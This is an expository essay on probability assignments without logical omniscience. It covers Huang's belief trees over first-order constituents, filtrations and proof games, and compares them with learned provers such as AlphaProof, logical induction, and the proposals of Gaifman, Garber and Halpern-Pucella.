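A depth-2 constituent consists of 512 yes-or-no answers, which fit in 64 bytes. At depth 3, describing just one kind of x₁ takes 2^35 yes-or-no answers about which kinds of x₂ exist, or about four gigabytes. A constituent specifies whether each such kind of x₁ exists. Listing only the kinds that exist gives short descriptions of simple worlds, but most constituents have no short description.

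Normal forms are just as large. The depth-2 normal form of V, "every individual has an arrow running into it", has 2^480 constituents. An agent can describe them all as the ones in which 32 particular kinds are absent. But to find its belief in V, it must add up their weights, which is feasible only if the weights follow a simple pattern.

Random sampling does not help either. Drawing uniformly from the depth-2 constituents takes only 512 coin flips, one for each kind of individual. But the resulting constituent can be consistent only if all 256 kinds that fail the reappearance test come up "does not exist", which happens with probability 2^−256.

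The agent could flip coins for only the other 256 kinds. Sixteen of these require every x₂ to match x₁ in having, or lacking, an arrow to itself. None of the sixteen can exist in a world that contains both individuals with such an arrow and individuals without one, so at most about one draw in 65,000 describes a possible world. A Pathfinder player with uniform weights will therefore almost always present an impossible constituent at depth 2. The opponent can win by always challenging at that depth, without learning to tell one constituent from another.

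### Super constituents and filtrations

A super constituent is a group of constituents of equal depth, joined by "or", that the agent treats as one possibility. Its weight is the total weight of its members. A filtration divides the constituents of every depth into groups so that the children of a group's members make up one or more whole groups at the next depth. Filtrations range from the coarsest, which has one group at each depth, to the finest, which gives every constituent its own group and so leaves the tree at its full size.

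Super constituents of the same depth exclude one another, as constituents do. A super constituent is trivially inconsistent if all its members are. The completeness theorem also carries over, because each super constituent has finitely many members, so some depth is great enough to expose all the inconsistent ones.

Constituents can be grouped by observing some kinds of individual and ignoring the rest. Two constituents belong to the same group if the same observed kinds exist under both. Observing 10 of the 512 kinds at depth 2 gives 2^10 = 1,024 groups, each with 2^502 members.

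The kinds an agent observes determine what it can express. V is false when at least one of 32 kinds exists, but 24 of these fail the reappearance test, so only eight matter. If we ignore impossible constituents, an agent that observes those eight and two others can express V as the four groups in which all eight are absent. The truth of U, "some individual has arrows running to every individual", depends on eight other kinds. The agent observes at most two of these, so at least one group contains both possible worlds where U is true and possible worlds where it is false, and therefore no selection of groups is equivalent to U.

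The agent also can no longer prove some theorems. To prove "if U then V", it must refute every constituent in which U is true and V is false. Some of these constituents share a group with a possible world, such as one that has individuals but no arrows. The agent can never refute that group, so it cannot prove the theorem unless the two fall into different groups at some greater depth.

An agent that observes kinds has far more to observe at depth 3, because each depth-2 description of an individual splits into more detailed ones. The original kind is absent only if all of these are absent, so the agent must observe every one of them to keep its groups compatible. A kind that lists even one possibility for x₂ splits into at least 2^(2^32) − 1 more detailed descriptions, a number with more than a billion digits. The agent would have much less to observe if it kept the ten earlier answers unchanged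 and added a few new yes-or-no questions at each depth. With n questions in all, there are at most 2^n groups.

Using fewer groups does not necessarily reduce the reasoning an agent has to do. The agent cannot check 2^502 members one at a time, so it has to refute the sentence that describes the whole group. This is an ordinary theorem-proving problem, which the tree was supposed to help with.

Grouping can also leave beliefs undefined. In the one-predicate example, suppose the agent groups the 256 depth-2 constituents by their depth-1 parents into four groups, each with weight 1/4. The normal form of W, "for every x there is a y with P(x) if and only if P(y)", contains all of the "no individuals" group but only part of each of the other three. The belief in W is 1/4 if the agent counts only whole groups and 1 if it counts every group that overlaps the normal form, compared with 0.36 in the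 full tree. Huang has no rule for such cases, and the natural result is a lower and an upper bound, as with belief functions.

### Grouping without loss

Huang calls a filtration complete if every consistent constituent has its own group, which may also contain impossible constituents. Every sentence is then equivalent to a disjunction of groups, because adding impossible constituents to a disjunction does not change when it is true. The four groups in the one-predicate example form a complete filtration, since each contains exactly one consistent constituent, and four such groups are enough at every depth.

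The finest filtration is complete and easy to compute, so Huang's statement that no complete filtration is computable is too strong. The statement does hold for a language with a relation like R if each group in the filtration must contain exactly one consistent constituent. If such a filtration were computable, counting its groups would give the number of consistent constituents at each depth, and Nelte proved that no algorithm can compute this number.

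Even if somebody supplied such a filtration, it would be too large to use. At depth 2 with one relation, at least 2^126 constituents are consistent, as the following construction shows:

1. Choose a standard relation for each pair of individuals. If neither has an arrow to itself, they are unrelated. Otherwise arrows run both ways between them.
2. Of the 512 kinds of individual, 128 allow these standard relations to individuals of both sorts. Two of the 128, one with an arrow to itself and one without, list all eight possibilities for x₂.
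3. Take any selection of the 128 that includes those two. To build a world that fits it, start with the standard relations and keep adding individuals of the two all-listing kinds to supply whatever other relations each individual needs.
4. The remaining 126 kinds may each be present or absent, which gives 2^126 different constituents.

A filtration that loses nothing therefore needs at least 2^126 groups at depth 2, or about 8.5 × 10^37. Any practical filtration for this language loses some sentences, even at depth 2.

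### Trailblazer

Since no single abstraction suits every theorem, Huang's second game, Trailblazer, lets the players choose abstractions as they go. It adds a third move to Pathfinder. A player who receives a super constituent can

- select a group one level deeper that refines it,
- challenge it as inconsistent, or
- refine it by splitting it into smaller groups of the same depth and passing one of them on.

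Suppose Ann passes Bob the group of all depth-2 constituents in which there are individuals and none has an arrow to itself. Some of the group's 2^256 − 1 members are consistent, so Bob would lose if he challenged. Instead, he splits the group by whether any individual has an outgoing arrow and whether any has an incoming one, and passes back the part with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. Every member of this part is impossible, but two of them pass the check at depth 2. Ann can challenge and win if the referee checks one level deeper. Bob needed only two questions to isolate the contradiction, and neither player had to list any constituents.

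The rules also let the players avoid detail altogether. The group of all constituents at a given depth is always consistent, so two players can select it at every depth, draw every game and learn nothing. The formal rule for refining also lets a player return a group unchanged. A usable version would need to forbid empty refinements and reward players for adding detail. Huang leaves open the question of implementing Trailblazer efficiently and is unsure whether anyone can resolve the technical problems.

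### Definitions and depth

Mathematicians also manage complexity by introducing definitions, which have the opposite effect on the tree. Huang reports that Hintikka and Raimo Tuomela showed in 1970 that explicit definitions can reveal a contradiction at a shallower depth, even though one could always replace the defined terms with their definitions.

The constituent in which arrows leave but never arrive is an example. Without definitions, the check exposes it only at depth 3. Now define a "target" as an individual with an incoming arrow, and state the definition as two axioms of depth 2:

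- For every x, if x is a target, then some y has an arrow to x.
- For all x and y, if an arrow runs from x to y, then y is a target.

In this constituent nothing has an arrow to x₁, so by the first axiom x₁ is not a target. x₁ has an arrow to some x₂, so by the second axiom x₂ is a target. The constituent fails the deletion test at depth 2 because a target exists in the description left by deleting x₁ but not in the one left by deleting x₂. The word "target" expresses a fact about x₂ that would otherwise require a third quantifier.

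The new predicate makes each level wider. Adding "target" to R raises the number of kinds of individual at depth 2 from 512 to 2² × 2^16 = 262,144. But going to depth 3 without the definition involves 2^(2^35 + 1) kinds. A good definition can therefore avoid far more kinds than it adds, and unlike a coarser filtration, it keeps every theorem provable. Similarly, removing lemmas from a proof in an ordinary proof system can make it super-exponentially longer.

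### Proofs assembled from components

Huang (2020) returns to the full list of constituents and changes what counts as a proof. Sentences of a given depth are represented as vectors in a space with one axis for each constituent. A sentence's vector is non-zero on exactly the axes for the constituents in its normal form, so the vector for W has 16 non-zero coordinates out of 256.

Sentences with no constituents in common have perpendicular vectors and cannot both be true. The paper reverses this, wrongly claiming that sentences that exclude each other always have perpendicular vectors. An inconsistent constituent is a counterexample, because it excludes itself but its vector is not perpendicular to itself.

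Because the axes are separate, a prover can take one constituent, or component, at a time and check whether it is consistent and whether it belongs to the sentence's normal form. The paper's definition of a component proof requires every constituent to pass both checks, which would be impossible if any constituent were inconsistent. The correct condition is that every consistent constituent belongs to the normal form, as follows from an earlier proposition in the paper.

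A theorem prover can show that a constituent is inconsistent, and a model checker, which tests whether a given structure makes a sentence true, can show that one is consistent. For W, four structures confirm the four consistent constituents: an empty one, one with a single red individual, one with a single non-red individual, and one with both. The prover must then refute the 240 constituents outside the normal form, which it can do in four steps because each marks at least one of the impossible kinds 3, 4, 6 and 8 as existing.

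In a component proof, a mistake about one constituent does not affect the answers about the others, whereas an ordinary proof fails if one step is wrong. Huang measures the error of a component proof by counting its wrong answers, and calls a proof with at least one error "partially correct".

This count is a poor measure of a proof's quality. A program that labels every constituent inconsistent is wrong about only 4 of the 256 in the one-predicate example, yet it accepts every sentence, including contradictions. With the relation R, it would be wrong about fewer than one in 10^77 depth-2 constituents.

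### Later work with constituents

No preprint since mid-2020 is known to implement Huang's trees or games. Constituents are instead used in semantic communication, which studies how to transmit the meaning of a message rather than its exact wording. *On The Theory of Semantic Information and Communication for Logical Inference* (2024) assigns probabilities to constituents and adds them to get the probability of a sentence. *DISCD* (2025) compares constituents to the basis vectors of a space, much as Huang's 2020 paper does.

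These probabilities differ in purpose from Huang's because they represent uncertainty about the world, which evidence reduces. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making* (2026) gives equal prior probability to constituents with the same number of existing kinds, and zero to combinations that logic rules out. Somebody must therefore identify the impossible combinations before the system starts, whereas Huang's agent has to discover them.

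### Provers that learn an estimate

Programs that learn to prove theorems don't list possible worlds. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AlphaProof builds a proof from tactics, which are commands that simplify a goal or split it into subgoals. A neural network takes the current goals as input and outputs candidate tactics and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will need. A tree search uses these estimates to choose which partial proof to extend next.

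The system receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so a goal that needs about seven more tactics has a value of about −7. When a goal splits into subgoals, the hardest one determines the value. If one subgoal needs three tactics and another needs seven, the value is −7 rather than −10.

AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model translated from about one million problems in ordinary language. It tried to prove some statements and disprove others, and learned from the attempts that succeeded. This phase took about 80,000 days of processor time on Google's specialised chips. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry.

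*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents an open system with the same basic design as AlphaProof that used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. It estimates the remaining depth of the proof, which it first learns to do from 92,927 proof trees extracted from human work. With 16 attempts at each problem, it solves 50.8% of MiniF2F, a standard test of competition mathematics. *Aristotle* (2025) also combines tree search with a learned estimate. Language models that write proofs as text now score higher on MiniF2F, and Kripner and Straka cite 99.6% for one of them, Seed-Prover.

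In all these systems soundness depends on the proof checker, so a bad estimate only wastes time. But Kripner and Straka found that their program's interface to Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they export every proof as separate code and verify it again. Huang's prover instead takes its verdicts directly from the tree, so it has no second check to catch a consistent constituent wrongly set to 0.

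A learned estimate has practical advantages over the tree. The network computes it from the text of a goal, without needing a normal form, and can apply experience from old problems to new ones. The network also predicts how much work remains, whereas a belief of 0.36 in W doesn't indicate that a single round of checking would settle W.

The estimate is not a degree of belief, however. A statement and its negation can both have a value of −7 without any error in the system, whereas a belief tree always gives them probabilities that add up to 1. The system has no fixed rule for changing the estimates of related claims when one claim is refuted, and no theorem guarantees that the estimates converge to the truth.

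AlphaProof and NanoProof also learn little from an independent statement, because they train on successful attempts. Such a statement can still have a definite place in a belief tree, because a consistent constituent keeps its weight however long the agent searches for a contradiction.

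## Other probability assignments without logical omniscience

The weights in a belief tree are degrees of belief, unlike the estimates inside a learned prover, so an agent can bet on them and lose. Before its first check, the agent in the one-predicate example believes W, "for every x there is a y with P(x) if and only if P(y)", to degree 0.36. It will therefore accept 36 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if W is true. W is valid, so the agent must pay the dollar and loses 64 cents whatever the world is like.

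The alternatives to the belief tree differ in which sure losses of this kind they prevent and in how much logic an agent must know to avoid them.

### Savage's difficulty and Hacking's reply

The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, raised the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the theory requires the person to be certain of it. To comply, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

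Suppose the prize for naming the digit is one dollar. Someone who gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% expects ten cents from a guess and a dollar from a computed answer, so the computation is worth up to 90 cents. A logically omniscient agent is already certain of the digit, so the computation is worth nothing to it, and the standard theory therefore cannot represent the choice between guessing and computing that Savage's bettor faces.

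Ian Hacking replied in the same year with *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted in 1988), which begins with Savage's example. He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. Someone may know the premises of an argument without having drawn the conclusion, and until they draw it, it is still possible for them that the conclusion is false. A set of bets then shows that a person is incoherent only if they would lose in every possibility they have not yet excluded.

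By this standard, the belief tree is coherent at any one moment. Before the check, all 256 depth-2 constituents are open, and W is false at 240 of them. There the agent keeps its 36 cents, so from its point of view the loss is not certain. After the check, W is true at every remaining constituent, and the agent's price has risen to a dollar. By de Finetti's theorem, no set of bets at the agent's prices at either stage loses at every constituent it has not yet refuted.

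Hacking's standard does not protect the agent from exploitation over time. He pointed out that the betting argument concerns beliefs held at one moment and does not by itself require anyone to update them by conditioning. Renormalisation differs from conditioning, so a bookmaker who knew what the check would refute could sell the agent a ticket for 88 cents and buy it back for 25.

The standard is also too lenient. An agent that never runs the check can price W at 36 cents forever and still be coherent relative to what it has worked out. The philosopher Ellery Eells criticised Hacking's proposal in 1990, and both men wanted a weaker form of the betting argument that would still distinguish good reasoning from bad.

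### A pattern that the tree never learns

A single loss of 64 cents may be a fair price for not having done the logic yet. Repeated losses of the same kind are harder to excuse. For each number d, let T_d be the sentence

"for all x₁, …, x_d, if they all have the same colour, then there is a y of that colour",

where the colours are red and not red. Each of these sentences is valid, because y can be x₁. T₁ says the same as W, and T_d has quantifier depth d + 1.

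Suppose the agent checks the depths in order, starting from 1, and each constituent initially divides its weight equally among its children. When the agent has just finished depth d, it gives weight 1/4 to each of the four consistent constituents of that depth. T_d is one level deeper, so the agent's belief in T_d depends on children it has not yet checked.

The agent's belief in T₁ is 0.36. For d = 2, the constituent "red individuals only" has 32,767 children at depth 3, and T₂ holds at only 7 of them. The constituent with both colours contributes almost nothing, and "no individuals" contributes its full 1/4, so the agent's belief in T₂ is about 0.2501. At later stages, the belief in T_d falls further towards 1/4.

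A bettor can exploit this without knowing much logic. Each time the agent finishes a depth d, the bettor buys a ticket on T_d for at most 36 cents. When the agent finishes depth d + 1, it is certain of T_d and owes the bettor a dollar. The bettor makes at least 64 cents a round and never has more than 36 cents at risk. After a thousand rounds, the agent has become certain of a thousand of these sentences but still prices the next one at about 25 cents.

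The convergence theorem for belief trees is consistent with this. It guarantees that belief in each sentence eventually becomes correct, but there is always another sentence that the agent does not yet believe. Huang's later method of weighting constituents by known examples does not help for long, because the number of inconsistent siblings soon outgrows any fixed number of examples. With α = 1 and ten known structures in which everything is red, the consistent child of "red individuals only" at depth 3 has 11 of the 32,777 points.

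### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group in California, took this kind of repeated loss as the mark of bad reasoning. In *Logical Induction* they treat probabilities as prices in a market. A ticket on a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner must buy or sell at the prices it posts. The definition has four parts:

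- **A deductive process** is a growing series of finite sets D₁, D₂, D₃, … of sentences. Dₙ might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- **A market** is a computable series of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n, between 0 and 1.
- **A trader** is a program that produces a strategy each day. For each of finitely many sentences, the strategy gives the number of tickets to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices up to that day. A trader is efficient if it can write its strategy for day n in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of n.
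- **A plausible world** on day n is an assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences that obeys the truth tables and makes everything in Dₙ true. It may still be impossible, since it treats a quantified sentence as a unit and need not respect laws that nobody has derived yet.

On each day, a trader's cash and tickets have a value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

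For example, suppose that a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has risked at most t/2 dollars by then. Afterwards it makes 50 cents on every ticket, so it exploits the market.

The definition uses plausible worlds to value tickets because a trader can profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose that "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents, for five dollars in all. Once the process has produced "A or B", at least ten of the twenty tickets pay a dollar each in every plausible world, so the trader is at least five dollars ahead.

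The same reasoning shows that the belief tree is not a logical inductor. The bettor who buys T_d at each stage is an efficient trader, since writing T_d takes only slightly longer as d increases.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm has to find prices against traders that respond to those same prices. If a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, it would trade at any price the algorithm chose. Because strategies are continuous, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

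The first component, MarketMaker, uses this fact against a single trader. One can adjust each price by adding the number of tickets the trader would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, and then cutting off the result at 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys a ticket only if it costs a dollar and sells one only if it costs nothing, so it cannot make a profit in any world.

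For instance, if a trader buys 1 − 2p tickets on W at price p, the adjusted price is p + 1 − 2p = 1 − p. This equals p when p is 1/2, and at that price the trader buys nothing. A trader that buys one ticket at any price pushes the price to 1.

The exact solution may not be a fraction, so MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's gains over all days then add up to less than one dollar.

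Three more components combine all efficient traders into one:

1. A program lists every pair of a trading program and a limit on its running time. If a program exceeds its limit or produces nonsense, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.
2. Budgeter scales down a trader's purchases so that it can never lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.
3. TradingFirm adds up the trades of all these traders, giving the k-th trader with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). The k-th trader joins on day k, so the firm is always finite. Its total losses cannot exceed two dollars.

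If any efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would exploit it too, because the firm contains a fixed fraction of that trader's trades and its other members can lose only a limited amount. Each day MarketMaker sets prices against the firm, so the firm cannot exploit the market, and neither can any efficient trader.

### What a logical inductor learns

Most of the theorems have the same form of proof: if the prices lacked some property, a simple trader could exploit them.

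The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If it kept moving between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high.

**Coherence in the limit.** The limiting prices are coherent probabilities, and any sentence that is not refutable has a limit above 0. If its limit were 0, a trader with one dollar could buy a ticket on the sentence when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, ending up with infinitely many tickets, all of which pay in some plausible world.

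**Pricing theorems before they are proved.** If an efficient program can list theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then a logical inductor's price for φₙ on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If the price kept falling below 1 − ε, a trader could buy one ticket, wait for the proof, collect ε in profit and buy the next. The sentences T_d form such a series, so a logical inductor eventually prices each new one near a dollar before anyone has proved it, while the belief tree's price stays at about 25 cents.

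**Relations between sentences.** Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Long before anyone can run it on the n-th input, the inductor's probabilities for the three possible outputs add up to nearly 1. The inductor learns that exactly one of them is right before it can determine which, and an algorithm that only waits for proofs cannot do this.

**Frequencies.** If no strategy available to the traders can predict certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, which corresponds to the 10% probability that Savage's bettor needed.

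The inductor does not learn every general law from its instances. Suppose that the theory can prove "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" for each input separately but not for all inputs at once. The inductor's probability for each instance approaches 1, but its probability for the general sentence stays below 1 because that sentence is not a theorem. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner's probability for a general claim should approach 1 as the reasoner sees all its instances. No computable method can meet that condition and be coherent in the limit.

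### The price of these guarantees

The theorems describe what happens eventually and guarantee very little about any given day. Changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a market meets the logical induction criterion. For example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are set to 0.

The construction gives only a weak bound. The firm gains less than one dollar in total, and its other members lose at most two dollars. The k-th trader with budget b therefore gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars after it joins. If the trader who buys the sentences T_d at 36 cents is tenth on the list and has a budget of one dollar, the limit is 6,144 dollars, which allows nearly 9,600 mistakes at 64 cents each. If it is hundredth on the list, the limit is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars.

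Even a better proof could not provide a general algorithm for computing how long the prices of theorems take to settle. As with belief trees, such an algorithm would decide which sentences are theorems, and no algorithm can do that for a theory that can describe computations.

The running time, which *Logical Induction* describes as "abysmal", depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. Each day MarketMaker tries one list of prices after another, and if the firm trades in m sentences, testing a single list can involve 2^m combinations of true and false. The algorithm works on whatever sentences the traders trade in, so a user can't direct it to a particular conjecture. It also doesn't decide which computations are worth running, so in Savage's example it would supply the 10% but leave open whether to do the computation.

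*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the framework, calls the criterion a partial solution and notes that polynomial running time is not essential to it. Using simpler traders would make the market faster, but it would learn fewer patterns.

### Gaifman's restricted deductions

Gaifman returned to the problem in 2004 with a proposal that uses neither markets nor limits. The agent has probabilities only for a finite set of sentences, and it may use only derivations in which every line belongs to that set. The usual rules of probability apply relative to those derivations, so the agent must be certain of any sentence it can derive within the set and must assign two sentences equal probability if it can derive their equivalence there. It may doubt a valid sentence if every proof of that sentence includes a line outside the set.

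Let N be a particular number near one million, and suppose that the set contains "N is prime", "2 divides N", "3 divides N", "5 divides N" and the steps that connect them, but not the steps of a full test for primes. About 7% of numbers this size are prime, so 0.07 is a sensible initial probability for "N is prime", whereas a logically omniscient agent would start at 0 or 1. If the agent divides N by 2, 3 and 5 and finds a remainder each time, conditioning on those results raises the probability to about 0.07 × 30/8, or roughly 0.26, because every prime this size passes all three tests but only 8 in 30 numbers do.

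This is ordinary Bayesian learning applied to arithmetic, and it works immediately rather than after an unknown number of days of training. Within the set, a bookmaker who relies only on the permitted derivations cannot inflict a sure loss, but one who runs the full test can.

The difficulty is that a person has to choose which sentences and proof steps the set includes, whereas quantifier depth gives the belief tree a systematic series of limits. When the agent moves to a larger set, new derivations may force some probabilities to 0 or 1, but the definition does not specify how the others should change. If the sets eventually include every sentence and every step of every proof, the agent becomes certain of each theorem in turn, but its probabilities for undecidable sentences might never converge.

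### Entailments as new facts

Daniel Garber's proposal of 1983 addressed the case of Mercury's orbit, in which scientists learn that a new theory entails something they have known for years. Garber added a new basic sentence to the language for each claim of the form "A entails B". To the probability function this sentence is an atom, like "it is raining", so its probability can lie strictly between 0 and 1. One extra condition gives it some of its meaning: whenever A and "A entails B" both hold, B must hold too. In symbols, with X for "A entails B",

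P(A and X and B) = P(A and X).

Let H be Einstein's field equations, E the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and X the claim that H entails E. Everyone already accepts E, so P(E) = 1 and conditioning on E changes nothing. But suppose P(H) = 0.3, P(X) = 0.5 and P(H and X) = 0.2. When a physicist derives E from H, she learns X, and conditioning on X raises the probability of H to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

Garber showed that such assignments exist, so a Bayesian can learn from a derivation. The condition does not guarantee that the derivation will favour the theory. With P(H and X) = 0.1 instead, the same derivation would lower the probability of H to 0.2. Eells also criticised Garber's argument. Like Huang's agent, Garber's remains certain of every truth-table tautology, and its beliefs about entailments need not agree with each other beyond what the condition requires.

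A belief tree needs no extra sentences of this kind to represent doubt about whether E is true if H is, because the agent's belief in "if H then E" can be below 1. But the tree has no sentence for "H entails E", so it cannot represent a separate opinion about whether a proof exists. A logical inductor over arithmetic has prices for both sentences, since arithmetic can express claims about proofs. *Logical Induction* claims only a weak solution to Garber's problem, because although the market gets better at finding patterns in old data, it finds them by trying every efficient strategy and does not explain how scientists invent theories.

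### Awareness, algorithms and impossible worlds

Logicians who study knowledge without degrees have developed their own ways to avoid omniscience. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four of them:

- **Syntactic.** A list states which sentences the agent knows.
- **Awareness.** The agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world the agent considers possible and the agent is also aware of it.
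- **Algorithmic knowledge.** The agent knows a sentence if its algorithm answers "yes" when given that sentence. The algorithm may also answer "no" or "?".
- **Impossible worlds.** The agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world the agent considers possible, and some of these worlds may break the laws of logic.

The four approaches are equally expressive in one sense, because each can describe an agent that knows exactly the sentences on any finite list, even a contradictory one. With impossible worlds, the agent can consider just one world possible, where only the listed sentences are true. With awareness, the agent can consider no world possible. Every sentence is then true in all the worlds it considers, so it knows exactly the sentences it is aware of.

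Halpern and Pucella show that the equivalence fails when the agent must consider at least one world possible. Under the awareness approach, everything the agent knows must then be true together in some genuine world, so the agent cannot know a contradiction. This matters for degrees of belief because an agent's probabilities must total 1, which requires at least one world to assign them to.

Awareness therefore models the belief of 0.36 in W poorly. W is true in every genuine world, so probabilities over those worlds assign it 1. An agent unaware of W might have no opinion about it, but once it considers W it must be certain. Gaifman's finite set, like awareness, leaves most sentences without a probability, but it also restricts the deductions, which lets an agent doubt the sentences that do have one.

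The belief tree is a restricted form of the impossible-worlds approach. An arbitrary impossible world can make any set of sentences true, but a constituent always obeys the truth tables, and every surviving constituent has passed a specified check. Huang's prover, which accepts a sentence when its probability is exactly 1, is an example of algorithmic knowledge. A logical inductor is also an example if prices replace the answers "yes", "no" and "?".

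### The three probability assignments compared

| | Belief tree | Logical induction | Gaifman's restricted deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalences enforced at once | Those that follow from truth tables, and others that the conversion to normal form reveals | None on any particular day | Those with a derivation inside the chosen set |
| Update rule | Renormalise within a branch after each refutation | Compute new prices each day against all the traders so far | Condition on a result, or move to a larger set |
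| Cost | 2^512 constituents at depth 2 with one relation | Computable, but far too slow to use | Depends on the set; up to 2^n combinations for n sentences |
| Behaviour in the limit | Belief in each sentence reaches its final, coherent value after finitely many changes | Prices approach coherent values | Certainty of each theorem if the sets grow to include every proof; other beliefs may never settle |
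| Protection from bets | From bets that lose at every unrefuted constituent, at one stage | From unlimited gains by any efficient trader with limited losses | From bettors who use only the permitted derivations |

The belief tree is stronger than logical induction in the first row of the table because it assigns probability 1 to Peirce's law from the beginning, while a logical inductor may assign it the wrong probability until its traders correct the error. Logical induction is stronger in the last row because its traders can apply what they learn from one sentence to others, while renormalisation in the tree only moves weight among descriptions the agent already has.

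Results that Mercier and colleagues published in 2026 show the most that any method can achieve in the limit row. No computable assignment is coherent with respect to Peano arithmetic, so a computable reasoner about arithmetic can at best approach coherence, as logical induction does. Gaifman's agent avoids this barrier by assigning probabilities to only a finite set of sentences at each stage. Those probabilities can be fully coherent relative to the permitted deductions, and a program can verify that they are.
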